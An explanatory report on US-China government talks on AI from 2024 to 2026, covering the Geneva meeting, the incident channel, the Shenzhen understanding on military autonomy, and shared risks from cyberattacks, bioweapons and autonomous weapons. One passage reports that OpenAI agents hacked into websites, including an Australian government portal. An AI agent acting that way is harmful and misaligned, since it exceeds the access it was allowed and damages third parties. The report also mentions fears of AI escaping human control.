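# The US-China Dialogue on AI: Prospects for Talks on Autonomous Weapons, Cyberattacks and Bioweapons

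## What is the US-China AI dialogue?

The US-China AI dialogue is a series of government talks between the United States and China on the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence (AI). Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to it in 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the American side. Bessent met his counterpart, Vice Premier He Lifeng, to set up the dialogue, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The arrangement also includes a channel through which each government would tell the other about a serious AI incident, though as of early December 2026 this is agreed only in principle. When the White House announced the channel in September, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would share. These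 details were still unsettled when The Straits Times previewed the leaders' November meeting in *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) offers a practical explanation for having a finance minister run talks about AI: the two countries' trade negotiators already met often, and theirs was one of the more stable channels available. The paper predicted that this would pull the talks towards trade questions, including export controls, the US rules that limit sales of advanced chips to China. The stated aims are broader. In a speech covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he wants the two sides to reduce shared risks, avoid misunderstandings and compare methods of testing AI models. Foreign Minister Wang Yi emphasised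 jointly preventing the misuse and abuse of AI, in remarks reported in The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026).

The United States and China matter most because the strongest models come from them. The best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in March 2026, according to Stanford figures cited by Fudan University. But Washington put the latest model from the Chinese company DeepSeek about eight months behind, according to The Standard's *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi Trump talks*. Singer (2026) argued in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that someone can misuse a model to do catastrophic harm anywhere, no matter where a company built it.

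### Two names for the same talks

Washington calls the talks the US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue, while Beijing calls them the China-US AI Dialogue. Their accounts otherwise nearly match. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes an exchange of views on AI-related risks and benefits, and the White House fact sheet uses the same phrase with "SI" in place of "AI".

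The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, and an executive order tells federal agencies to do the same. Researchers normally reserve the term for a hypothetical system that outperforms people at every intellectual task. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes the order's definition, which gives the term the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" has in federal law. Subsection (3) of the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. § 9401* defines that as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, which includes spam filters as well as the largest chatbots. The American title of the talks therefore doesn't indicate how advanced the AI under discussion has to be.

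Trump told reporters that his reason for the change was that "artificial" means fake, "and it's not fake", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The order also directs the president's science adviser to draft a legal definition of super intelligence and assess whether that definition should modify or replace the existing one for AI.

According to the White House, the two leaders agreed to use the new term, "SI". In Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson "respects the US side's wording" but still writes "artificial intelligence". In official statements about the dialogue, "SI" and "AI" refer to the same technology.

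### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so which models count changes with every major release. The White House's executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Treasury to write a classified benchmark for identifying frontier models. The NSA then applies it to new models, as heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* explains. Because the benchmark is classified, Chinese negotiators have no public document that shows which models Washington counts as frontier models.

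An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser or a command line. An agent can do damage directly, whereas a chatbot's bad answer has no effect until a person acts on it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, acknowledged in 2026 that its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Such incidents can happen without an order from either government, which is one reason they are on the agenda.

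Official talks bring together people who can commit their governments, while unofficial talks, which diplomats often call Track 2, bring together scholars, scientists and former officials, who cannot. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* recounts an April 2026 trip in which a group from an American think tank spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing discussing the danger that advanced AI might escape human control. People in unofficial talks can suggest ideas before any official has to defend them. In Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves*, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, suggested a no-blame hotline for suspected AI incidents. The two governments agreed to set up a channel months later, though this doesn't prove that her suggestion influenced them.

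A confidence-building measure is a step that makes it less likely that one side will misread the other, without limiting the forces of either. The incident channel would be one. Another is the memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries that both governments agreed in September to sign. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) proposed a looser measure, in which each side would tell the other how it thinks AI could cause a nuclear crisis to escalate. None of these steps would take any weapons out of service, which makes them easier to agree on but limits what they can achieve.

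### What each kind of agreement binds a state to do

A dialogue commits governments only to meet and talk, and either side can stop attending without breaking any law. Some of its advocates wanted this limited commitment. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) wrote in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* that the dialogue should lay the groundwork for a common understanding and should not include negotiating specific outcomes.

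A spoken understanding requires more because it concerns conduct. The main example is the Shenzhen understanding of 19 November 2026. Bessent reported the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". If one side ignores a political promise of this kind, the other can complain and withhold cooperation elsewhere, but it has no agreed text to cite. The scope of this promise is also uncertain, because Bessent spoke of human involvement in "any military decisions" as well, which is much wider. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, the White House had not yet published its own account of the meeting on 20 November. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* quotes Xi, via Xinhua, as saying that the two countries should make sure AI always stays under human control, but the quoted passage does not mention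 weapons.

A public statement that both governments confirm is not law, but it is a little firmer because neither country can easily deny having made it. In 2024, for example, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that people, not AI, should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

A treaty binds a state under international law. It sets out what each party must do, usually defines its terms, and often includes a way to check compliance. A state stays bound after the leader who signed has left office, unless it withdraws. An American president needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty. Few observers expect one for AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, called an arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in AFP's preview of the November meeting, which The Straits Times republished.

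### Three shared concerns and three different incentives

Before Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, analysts said the US and China both feared autonomous weapons, cyberattacks, and new biological weapons designed with the help of AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action.

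Other lists from the same months only partly overlap. A centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing named cyber operations, biological research and autonomous military systems as sources of instability that cross borders, and added disinformation. According to the Fudan analysts, the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering failures or loss of control of frontier models, autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably, and the use of openly available models for large attacks by non-state actors, meaning people or groups that do not act for a government, such as criminal gangs or terrorist groups. That list does not explicitly mention biology. Observers thus supplied the framing of three concerns, and the September announcements of the dialogue mention only "risks and benefits".

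Calling a concern mutual also doesn't show what each government would give up to address it. Sorting autonomous weapons, cyberattacks and bioweapons by the two governments' incentives makes those differences clearer. This report infers the sorting from the two states' interests, and it does not come from officials or the analysts who drew up the lists.

The two states' interests are closest on preventing a biological attack by a non-state actor. A terrorist group with a pathogen would endanger people in both countries, and neither government would lose a policy tool of its own by making such an attack harder. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, is sceptical of talks with Beijing and favours tighter export controls, but he too wrote that such a weapon "could pose catastrophic risks to both the United States and China". Bessent said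 in May that the two countries would set up a "protocol" to keep frontier models out of the hands of non-state actors. The Fudan analysts note that such cooperation needs little trust, because each side would be protecting itself.

The dialogue still needs some trust. In the article that The Standard quotes, McGuire sees little willingness in China to make and keep robust commitments on AI safety. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) says the two countries' mutual distrust over COVID-19 complicates any discussion of misuse.

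The United States and China have mixed incentives to cooperate against cyberattacks. Criminals with a capable AI model threaten banks and infrastructure in both countries, so both governments have an interest in stopping them. But each state also attacks the other, and a model that finds unknown software flaws is as useful for breaking into a rival's networks as for defending one's own. Singer observes that Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, models from the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI, had found vulnerabilities that experts had missed for decades, and that Chinese models would probably soon match them. A government that agreed to keep such abilities from hackers would have to decide whether the agreement applied to its own intelligence services.

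The two sides also disagree about where the danger comes from. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous* (Frudd, 2026) reports a November interview in which Bessent said that any AI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models". OpenAI's admission about its own agents shows that this is too sweeping. The remark also fails to distinguish an attack by the Chinese state from one by a criminal using a Chinese model, which Beijing might help with.

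By this reasoning, autonomous weapons are the hardest of the three, because restraint might mean giving up a military advantage. A weapon that chooses its own targets can react faster than a human operator and can keep working when an enemy jams its radio link. A country that requires a human in every decision gives up some of this advantage, and becomes safer only if its rival does the same. The United States is moving away from restraint. On 30 September 2026, seven weeks before the Shenzhen understanding, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's AI and drone capabilities, as Frudd also reports. Two bills that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June to preserve human judgment and accountability in military AI had not passed by late November.

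CNAS reaches nearly the opposite conclusion and calls military AI the most tractable issue. It argues that both governments want strategic stability and want to avoid unintended escalation, while on misuse, commerce and the social effects of AI they either distrust each other or compete. Much of the disagreement disappears once the type of agreement is specified. CNAS has in mind talks that keep AI from setting off a crisis or help leaders stop one from growing. Chinese analysts whom the South China Morning Post consulted before the May summit also expected communication channels on military AI risks to come first. CNAS may well be right that such measures, which leave both arsenals alone, are tractable, but that doesn't mean limits on the weapons themselves are. The Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent described it, supports the CNAS view because it is a military commitment, but it names no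 weapon or programme that either country would have to give up.

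## Why did official talks on AI produce so little between 2024 and early 2026?

The dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed to in 2026 was a second attempt. Biden and Xi had agreed to government talks on AI in November 2023, and officials from both countries met in Geneva in May 2024. They held no other official meeting devoted to AI before Trump and Xi revived the idea. Observers have blamed conflicting agendas, mismatched delegations, Beijing's preference for the United Nations, its anger over American export controls on chips, the American election, and the trade war that followed. Some of these explain why the Geneva meeting achieved little, and others why there wasn't another one.

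### The agreement of November 2023

Biden and Xi met on 15 November 2023 at Woodside, near San Francisco. Their governments' summaries of the meeting, known as readouts, already gave the AI talks different purposes. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) describes the talks as a way to address the risks of advanced AI and make it safer. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) lists AI alongside climate change as a field for cooperation and does not connect it with risk.

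The two countries also disagreed over technology from the start. Xi told Biden that American export controls, investment screening and sanctions "seriously hurt China's legitimate interests". According to the American account, Biden replied that he would keep preventing advanced American technology from being used to undermine US security.

The two governments took six months to arrange a meeting. After Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, met Wang Yi in January 2024, a US official told reporters that the AI talks would probably take place in the spring (White House, *Background Press Call on APNSA Jake Sullivan's Meeting*, 2024). Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Wang agreed in April to go ahead with the talks (Martina and Hunnicutt, *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*).

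American officials promised very little before the Geneva talks in 2024. Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss ‘AI Risk’* (2024) reports that one of them ruled out a joint statement, joint research and any bargaining over "technology protection policies", which include export controls. The purpose was to exchange views on technical risks. Washington had not sought a joint statement, so the lack of one should not count as a failure. But the official was also telling Beijing in advance that it could not negotiate over technology protection, the subject it cared about most.

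### What happened in Geneva

The delegations met on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council (NSC), led the American side with Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs's translation of the Chinese readout.

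Chhabra and Center brought officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. Yang's delegation was broader. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists officials from China's science ministry, industry ministry, economic planning commission and internet regulator, and from the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither government listed its defence ministry.

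The two sides published separate accounts afterwards. The table compares the White House statement with the Chinese account in CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024).

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Topics | Each side's approach to AI safety and risk management | Risks, global governance and AI's part in economic development |
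| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | US "restrictions and repression" in the field of AI |
| International rules | More global consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | A global framework, with the UN as the main channel |
| Future contact | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the presidents agreed in San Francisco |

The White House did not explain what it meant by misuse. The Chinese analyst who writes Geopolitechs took it to mean surveillance, disinformation and human rights abuses, which American officials had often raised. He called the meeting a "dialogue for the sake of dialogue" because the two sides agreed only that AI brings opportunities and risks and needs global governance. Still, he thought that discussing AI calmly at such a tense time was a success, and he expected a second round.

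### Why no second meeting followed

A second round came close to being scheduled. When Sullivan and Wang met again near Beijing on 27 and 28 August 2024, they agreed to hold one "at an appropriate time", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024). The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2024) mentions only "next steps" on AI safety and risk, and neither text gives a date. The first round had taken six months to arrange. At that pace, the second would have taken place in late February 2025, a month after Biden left office.

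Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima in November 2024, where they affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva meeting with this result. This is plausible but hard to establish, because the State Department was already pressing Beijing for such a declaration before the Geneva meeting, as Martina and Hunnicutt reported. Trump had already won the election when Biden and Xi met in Lima, and Xi said that China was ready to work with the new administration (White House, *Remarks by President Biden and President Xi Jinping*, 2024).

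The new Trump administration did not take up the offer on AI. A week after the Geneva talks, a commentary from RSIS (2024), a Singapore school of international affairs, had warned that Trump might suspend the dialogue if he won, but no further meeting was scheduled for him to suspend. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) says that the second round never reached the agenda after Trump's inauguration and that the arrangement was "effectively at a standstill". Center's envoy post also disappeared in the transition, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

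Relations then got much worse in spring 2025, when the two countries fought over tariffs, American chips and rare earths, a group of metals supplied mostly by China and needed for magnets and electronics. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Junmin Wang, a sociologist at the University of Memphis, described this period as the relationship's lowest point in about half a century. The effect on AI talks was probably indirect: senior officials who were trying to keep trade moving had little time for AI safety, and the talks were easy to neglect because no meeting was planned.

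Trump and Xi stopped the escalation when they met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society wrote in the DigiChina forum that each side pledged not to take steps the other would consider a major escalation, especially on chips and rare earths. The leaders also named AI as a promising area for cooperation, according to Fudan University, but they did not restart the talks. The meeting mainly helped the trade channel, from which the AI dialogue later grew.

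At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for official AI talks to resume. At the Munich Security Conference in February, former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic risks. On 6 May, a week before Trump flew to Beijing, the Wall Street Journal reported that the US and Chinese governments were considering an official dialogue on AI.

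### What continued without the governments

Unofficial talks went on throughout. During the week of the official talks in Geneva, a group of Americans and Chinese with close government ties was discussing AI in Thailand. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes their exchange as deeper than the official one. That August, former Treasury secretary Larry Summers and former Microsoft executive Craig Mundie co-chaired the American side of another unofficial dialogue, held by video. Their Chinese counterparts included a former ambassador to Washington, according to CPIFA's *The Second Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue Held Successfully* (2024).

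Two of these efforts produced texts that officials could use. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading Chinese and Western AI scientists. At the March 2024 meeting in Beijing, participants agreed on a statement of "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, or substantially helping anyone design weapons of mass destruction. The Chinese signatories included Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University.

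The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run an exchange on AI and national security since 2019. R. David Edelman, who has taken part in such talks for seven years, said in Brookings' *From Geneva AI security and US-China dialogue* that "mutual anxiety" about AI and national security seems to unite the two countries. MacCarthy and Schonander recount that participants in the exchange published a report in 2026 on the risks of AI in the hands of non-state actors. Bessent later presented the same subject as the purpose of official talks, in May 2026.

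These exchanges continued through a change of US president and a trade war. But according to the Asia Society, US officials, including those at the government's model-testing centre, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community.

The two governments also dealt with each other at the United Nations. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American-led resolution on safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, and in July it adopted a Chinese-led one on helping developing countries build AI capacity. Both passed without a vote, so neither government blocked the other's text. A US official told Breaking Defense that Washington had "negotiated very hard" with Beijing over the wording of the March resolution. But General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, and both resolutions leave out military uses of AI.

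### Did the two sides want to talk about different things?

The readouts from Geneva show that the two sides wanted to discuss different things. Washington wanted to talk about risk and China's use of AI, while Beijing wanted to talk about global governance and US restrictions on its access to technology. A Carnegie fellow quoted in Semafor's *China and US hold AI talks in Geneva this week* said Beijing also hoped to be seen as "a responsible power" with a leading part in international governance. Attending the talks was enough to serve that aim, even without an agreement.

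The difference extended beyond the official positions to several expert discussions that the Geopolitechs author attended in the months before Geneva. The Americans mostly asked whether China took catastrophic risks seriously, such as AI that helps someone make a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. Most of the Chinese participants were more concerned about their country's right to develop AI and the reach of American export controls. Some also doubted that Washington was in a position to lecture anyone, since Chinese companies already had to follow binding rules on safety evaluation and the watermarking of AI output, while Congress had passed no comparable law.

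In 2026 the agenda changed before the talks resumed. As the Fudan paper points out, Bessent's emphasis on non-state actors shifts attention from the two states' military and technological rivalry to a threat they share. At the 2024 talks in Geneva, the Americans had accused China of misusing AI, which made it hard for the Chinese delegation to cooperate, whereas neither government has to defend a terrorist group. The conflict of agendas is therefore a good explanation for the thin results of 2024, and the new framing probably made it easier to restart talks.

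The old conflict over chip exports could still return. In an AFP article published by TAG24, Sun Chenghao, a senior fellow at Tsinghua, suggested that the two sides deal with chip exports in separate meetings to improve the atmosphere. He would have no need to suggest this if Chinese officials no longer wanted to raise the subject.

### Did they send the wrong people?

The most common American account of the Geneva meeting is that the delegations were mismatched. According to the Institute for Peace & Diplomacy (2026), former NSC official Chris McGuire wrote that Washington sent leading technical experts who described shared catastrophic risks, while Beijing sent diplomats who talked about chip controls. Singer, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), describes the meeting similarly. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) also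 blame the mismatch for the stalled meeting and want each side to pair senior officials with real technical experts next time.

The official delegation lists only partly support McGuire's account. China's science ministry, industry ministry and internet regulator all attended, so it is wrong to say that Beijing sent only diplomats. McGuire also has a personal stake, because he served as deputy senior director in the NSC office that Chhabra led. The Asia Society disagrees with his praise of the American team. It says both sides relied on generalists from diplomatic and security offices, and that technical expertise was "sorely lacking" in Geneva. Chhabra and Center worked on technology policy rather than testing models, which may be why the two accounts describe the same officials so differently.

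The Chinese foreign ministry has an arms control department that negotiates on global AI governance, but Beijing put the department that manages relations with the United States in charge of the meeting. Geopolitechs took this as a sign that Beijing saw the meeting mainly as part of US-China relations and only secondarily as a discussion of AI safety. The foreign ministry also lacks the rank and budget to direct the ministries that regulate and fund AI, according to the Asia Society. Yang could present positions, but he probably could not have committed the internet regulator or the industry ministry to anything.

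All this helps explain why the meeting went poorly, but not why the governments didn't meet again for two years. In 2026 they agreed to resume talks before either had solved the problem. Bessent and He have far more political weight than Chhabra and Yang had, but they are no closer to the people who test models, and the Asia Society expects Bessent's small staff to be stretched.

### Did Beijing prefer the UN and hold out for chips?

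China's conduct suggests that it was interested in bilateral talks on safety, even though Beijing asked for the UN to be the main channel and objected to American technology restrictions in the same readout. It agreed to talks with Washington in November 2023, to a second round in August 2024 and to a new dialogue in May 2026. Export controls were in force each time, and China never made lifting them a condition for talks.

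Around the time of the May 2026 summit, Reuters reported that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip though not the company's best. This seems unlikely to have been a concession in exchange for talks. Nvidia had not delivered any of the chips when the Fudan paper was written later that month, and Beijing was hesitating over the purchases. The White House had also recently accused Chinese entities of copying American models on an "industrial scale".

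The chip dispute did more damage during the meeting than before it. Both sides could predict the complaints and refusals, yet they spent part of their only day together on a subject that Washington had already closed. Mistrust over chips also affects how each side interprets what the other says about safety. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* reports that Chinese state media had accused Washington of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. If Chinese officials believe this, they will see an American proposal to restrict dangerous models as another export control.

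Beijing has treated the UN as a place to write global rules, not as a substitute for talking to Washington, and it pursued both in 2024. Its preference for writing global rules at the UN has lasted. During the May 2026 summit, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote that AI governance must not become a closed club of a few technological powers. This preference did not prevent the bilateral dialogue, but it may limit what the dialogue can settle, particularly if Washington wants common standards that other countries would then have to accept.

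### Did politics and the calendar get in the way?

Turnover after the American election is the best explanation for why no second round took place, at least at first. The two governments had agreed to hold one, but the election came ten weeks later, and the officials who had run the first meeting lost their jobs or their offices. A ChinaTalk author observes that unrelated issues have derailed past talks and that others turned into "energetic airings of grievances". Some grievances were aired at the Geneva meeting, and unrelated issues got in the way in 2025.

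But timing doesn't explain the whole gap. Sixteen months passed between Trump's inauguration and the Beijing summit, and the Busan truce was in place for six of them. The White House could have held AI talks in that time if it had wanted them. According to the Asia Society, no agency in either country had both the ability to test advanced models and the authority to make decisions about them, so none had a strong reason to keep the channel open when officials changed.

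A new AI model seems to have ended the delay. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos from public release in spring 2026 because hackers could have exploited it, and that people across industry and government came to see it as an unprecedented cyberweapon. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society wrote in the DigiChina forum that Beijing at first suspected American hype or a pretext for denying China access, but then began to worry that American companies would hold powerful cyber tools that China could not get while Chinese telecom networks and infrastructure remained exposed. She thinks Mythos was at least partly behind the momentum before the summit.

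The timing supports her. Export controls, the preference for the UN and the shortage of technical officials all remained in May 2026, but both governments now had a recent example of the danger. Washington had also decided that talking carried little risk to its position. Bessent said the United States could discuss AI with China "because we are in the lead".

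## What did the two governments agree in 2026?

In 2026 the United States and China committed in writing to hold the dialogue on AI and to set up the incident channel. Both commitments date from Xi's visit to Washington in September and take up three sentences in each government's summary of the visit. Officials have stated everything else only in speeches, interviews and press briefings, including the promises to keep frontier models away from non-state actors and to keep humans involved in major military actions.

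### The Beijing summit in May

Trump was in Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The Pioneer's *Donald Trump claims fantastic trade deals with China during Beijing talks* (2026) reported that Bessent said the two governments were discussing "guardrails" for the use of AI. He also promised the "protocol" on non-state actors. A protocol can be a binding addition to a treaty, but there was no treaty to add to, so Bessent presumably meant a procedure that officials agree to follow. Neither government listed a protocol among the results of the next summit, in September.

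The written record of the May summit is thin. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that neither country's readout explicitly mentions technology. The White House fact sheet of 17 May, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), opens with a pledge of "strategic stability" and Trump's invitation to Xi to visit Washington in the autumn. That invitation in effect gave officials a deadline for arranging the AI talks.

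Beijing gave the clearest confirmation that the two presidents had agreed to talks. On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said in answer to a question that Trump and Xi had agreed to a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to state media (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). Guo said the two countries needed to promote AI's development and improve its governance. In Xinhua's report, he did not repeat Bessent's point about non-state actors. The White House and Chinese foreign ministry accounts of the 2023 agreement had differed in emphasis in much the same way.

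At the same summit, Trump and Xi chartered a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, according to a later White House fact sheet reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). They gave the AI talks no comparable charter.

### The first exchange, beside the trade talks

Another four months passed before the first session. In July, Asia Times (2026) predicted that the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property would top the agenda for Xi's visit. It reported that Chinese state media and commentators attributed Washington's interest to a fear of losing the AI race, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly developing ones, at a conference in Shanghai. Bessent had said in May that Washington could talk because it was ahead. If both publics believe their own side is negotiating from strength, the two governments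 can easily attend the talks but will find any concession harder to explain at home.

Bessent and He Lifeng met in New York over the weekend of 19 and 20 September, a few days before Xi arrived, for the eighth round of the two countries' trade consultations. They used part of it to discuss AI. On 24 September He Yadong, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry, called this the first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation mechanism, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. Officials from the two countries had already discussed AI outside that mechanism, in Geneva in 2024.

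Little is public about what the two teams said. The spokesperson listed the trade subjects, including tariff cuts and the new councils on trade and investment, but gave the AI talks one sentence. China Daily, also state media, calls the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The commerce ministry used the same three adjectives to describe a farm trade meeting in November, so they are weak evidence of how the AI talks went. Bessent called the New York meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). Berkowitz reports that Bessent concentrated on creating the incident channel.

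There may also be a separate written framework for the dialogue. *Bessent says a U.S.-China AI dialogue framework is now on paper* (Mark, 2026) cites the Japanese news agency Kyodo as reporting that Bessent said one exists. This is weak evidence, because it is a financial blog's summary of a wire report. If Bessent did say it, he may have meant a draft of the sentences that both governments published a few days later.

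### Xi's state visit and the two official texts

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. Before the summit, Trump wrote on social media that SI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too. At the White House on 24 September, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI development under human control, as Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports. Trump was playing down the need for change, while Xi was talking about a duty to manage the technology. The two remarks don't strictly contradict each other, because Xi did not propose a rule.

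The two governments issued separate summaries, not a joint statement. The White House posted *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) at about 11.30 p.m. on 25 September. Beijing did not comment immediately, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. On 26 September the state news agency Xinhua published China's list of eight outcomes as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also published the list, as *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), so it is an official statement as well as a news report.

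The table compares how the two texts cover AI. The American wording on the talks and the channel comes from The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), which quotes that part of the fact sheet directly. The American clause on the name is based on a paraphrase in Yeni Şafak's *China, US agree on tariff cuts for $30B in goods* (2026).

| Subject | White House fact sheet | Chinese list of outcomes |
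| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the technology | The two countries agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" for applicable technologies | No item on the name; "AI" throughout |
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" the US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | The two sides "agree on the establishment of" the China-US AI Dialogue |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
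| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | An agreement to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | An agreement to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

Apart from the name, the texts are so close that negotiators probably agreed these sentences together. They seem to have done the same on some other subjects, since both texts reject tolls on international waterways in the same words. The wording differs more where the governments disagreed. The White House reported an agreement that Iran "can never have a nuclear weapon", while the Chinese list refers to Iran honouring its commitment not to develop one.

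Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, which makes sense only if the New York session counted as part of the dialogue. Their deadlines differ slightly, since a meeting in October would satisfy the American wording but the Chinese wording requires one in November.

The name matters little, but Beijing's silence about it is a reason for caution about other announcements made by only one side. The far more important Shenzhen understanding has a similar problem, because no known Chinese text confirms its military part.

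The AI passages in both summaries contain nothing on non-state actors, weapons, model testing or human control, even though Xi had spoken about human control at the White House the day before the fact sheet came out. Intellectual property, which Asia Times had expected near the top of the agenda, is missing from the Chinese list and from Zaobao's *白宫发布“公平与对等”对华关系事实清单* (2026), a Singapore newspaper's detailed Chinese version of the American fact sheet.

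AI was also a small part of the summit's results. It is the seventh of eight items on the Chinese list. The Chinese text covers the planned memorandum on military crisis communications separately, in a closing paragraph. CBS News reported that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from growing. Neither government announced a working group for AI, although the Board of Trade already had one for agriculture.

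### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Bessent explained the dialogue's purpose more fully on 10 November, at a New York dinner for the sixtieth anniversary of the National Committee on US-China Relations, a non-profit that promotes ties between the two countries. He said the two sides should have no illusions about their differences on AI. According to the Reuters report reposted as *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he wanted the talks to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and expected the leaders' coming meeting in Shenzhen to advance them.

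The speech added two subjects to the September texts. Bessent said Washington expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command" of the technology. He did not say they had agreed to these exchanges, though he said they had agreed on a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

An exchange of best practices would also leave each government free to ignore what it learned. Two weeks later, Gilad Abiri argued in a Caixin opinion article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Neither government has publicly agreed to discuss such obligations, which would go further than comparing methods.

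In the reported passages of his speech, Bessent did not mention the protocol on non-state actors. In May he had presented the talks as a way to keep models from terrorists and criminals, but by November he was stressing misunderstandings between the two governments and incidents involving their models. These aims are compatible, but they require different people and information. Keeping a model from a terrorist group depends on controlling who can use it, while avoiding a misunderstanding depends mostly on reaching the right official in the other capital quickly.

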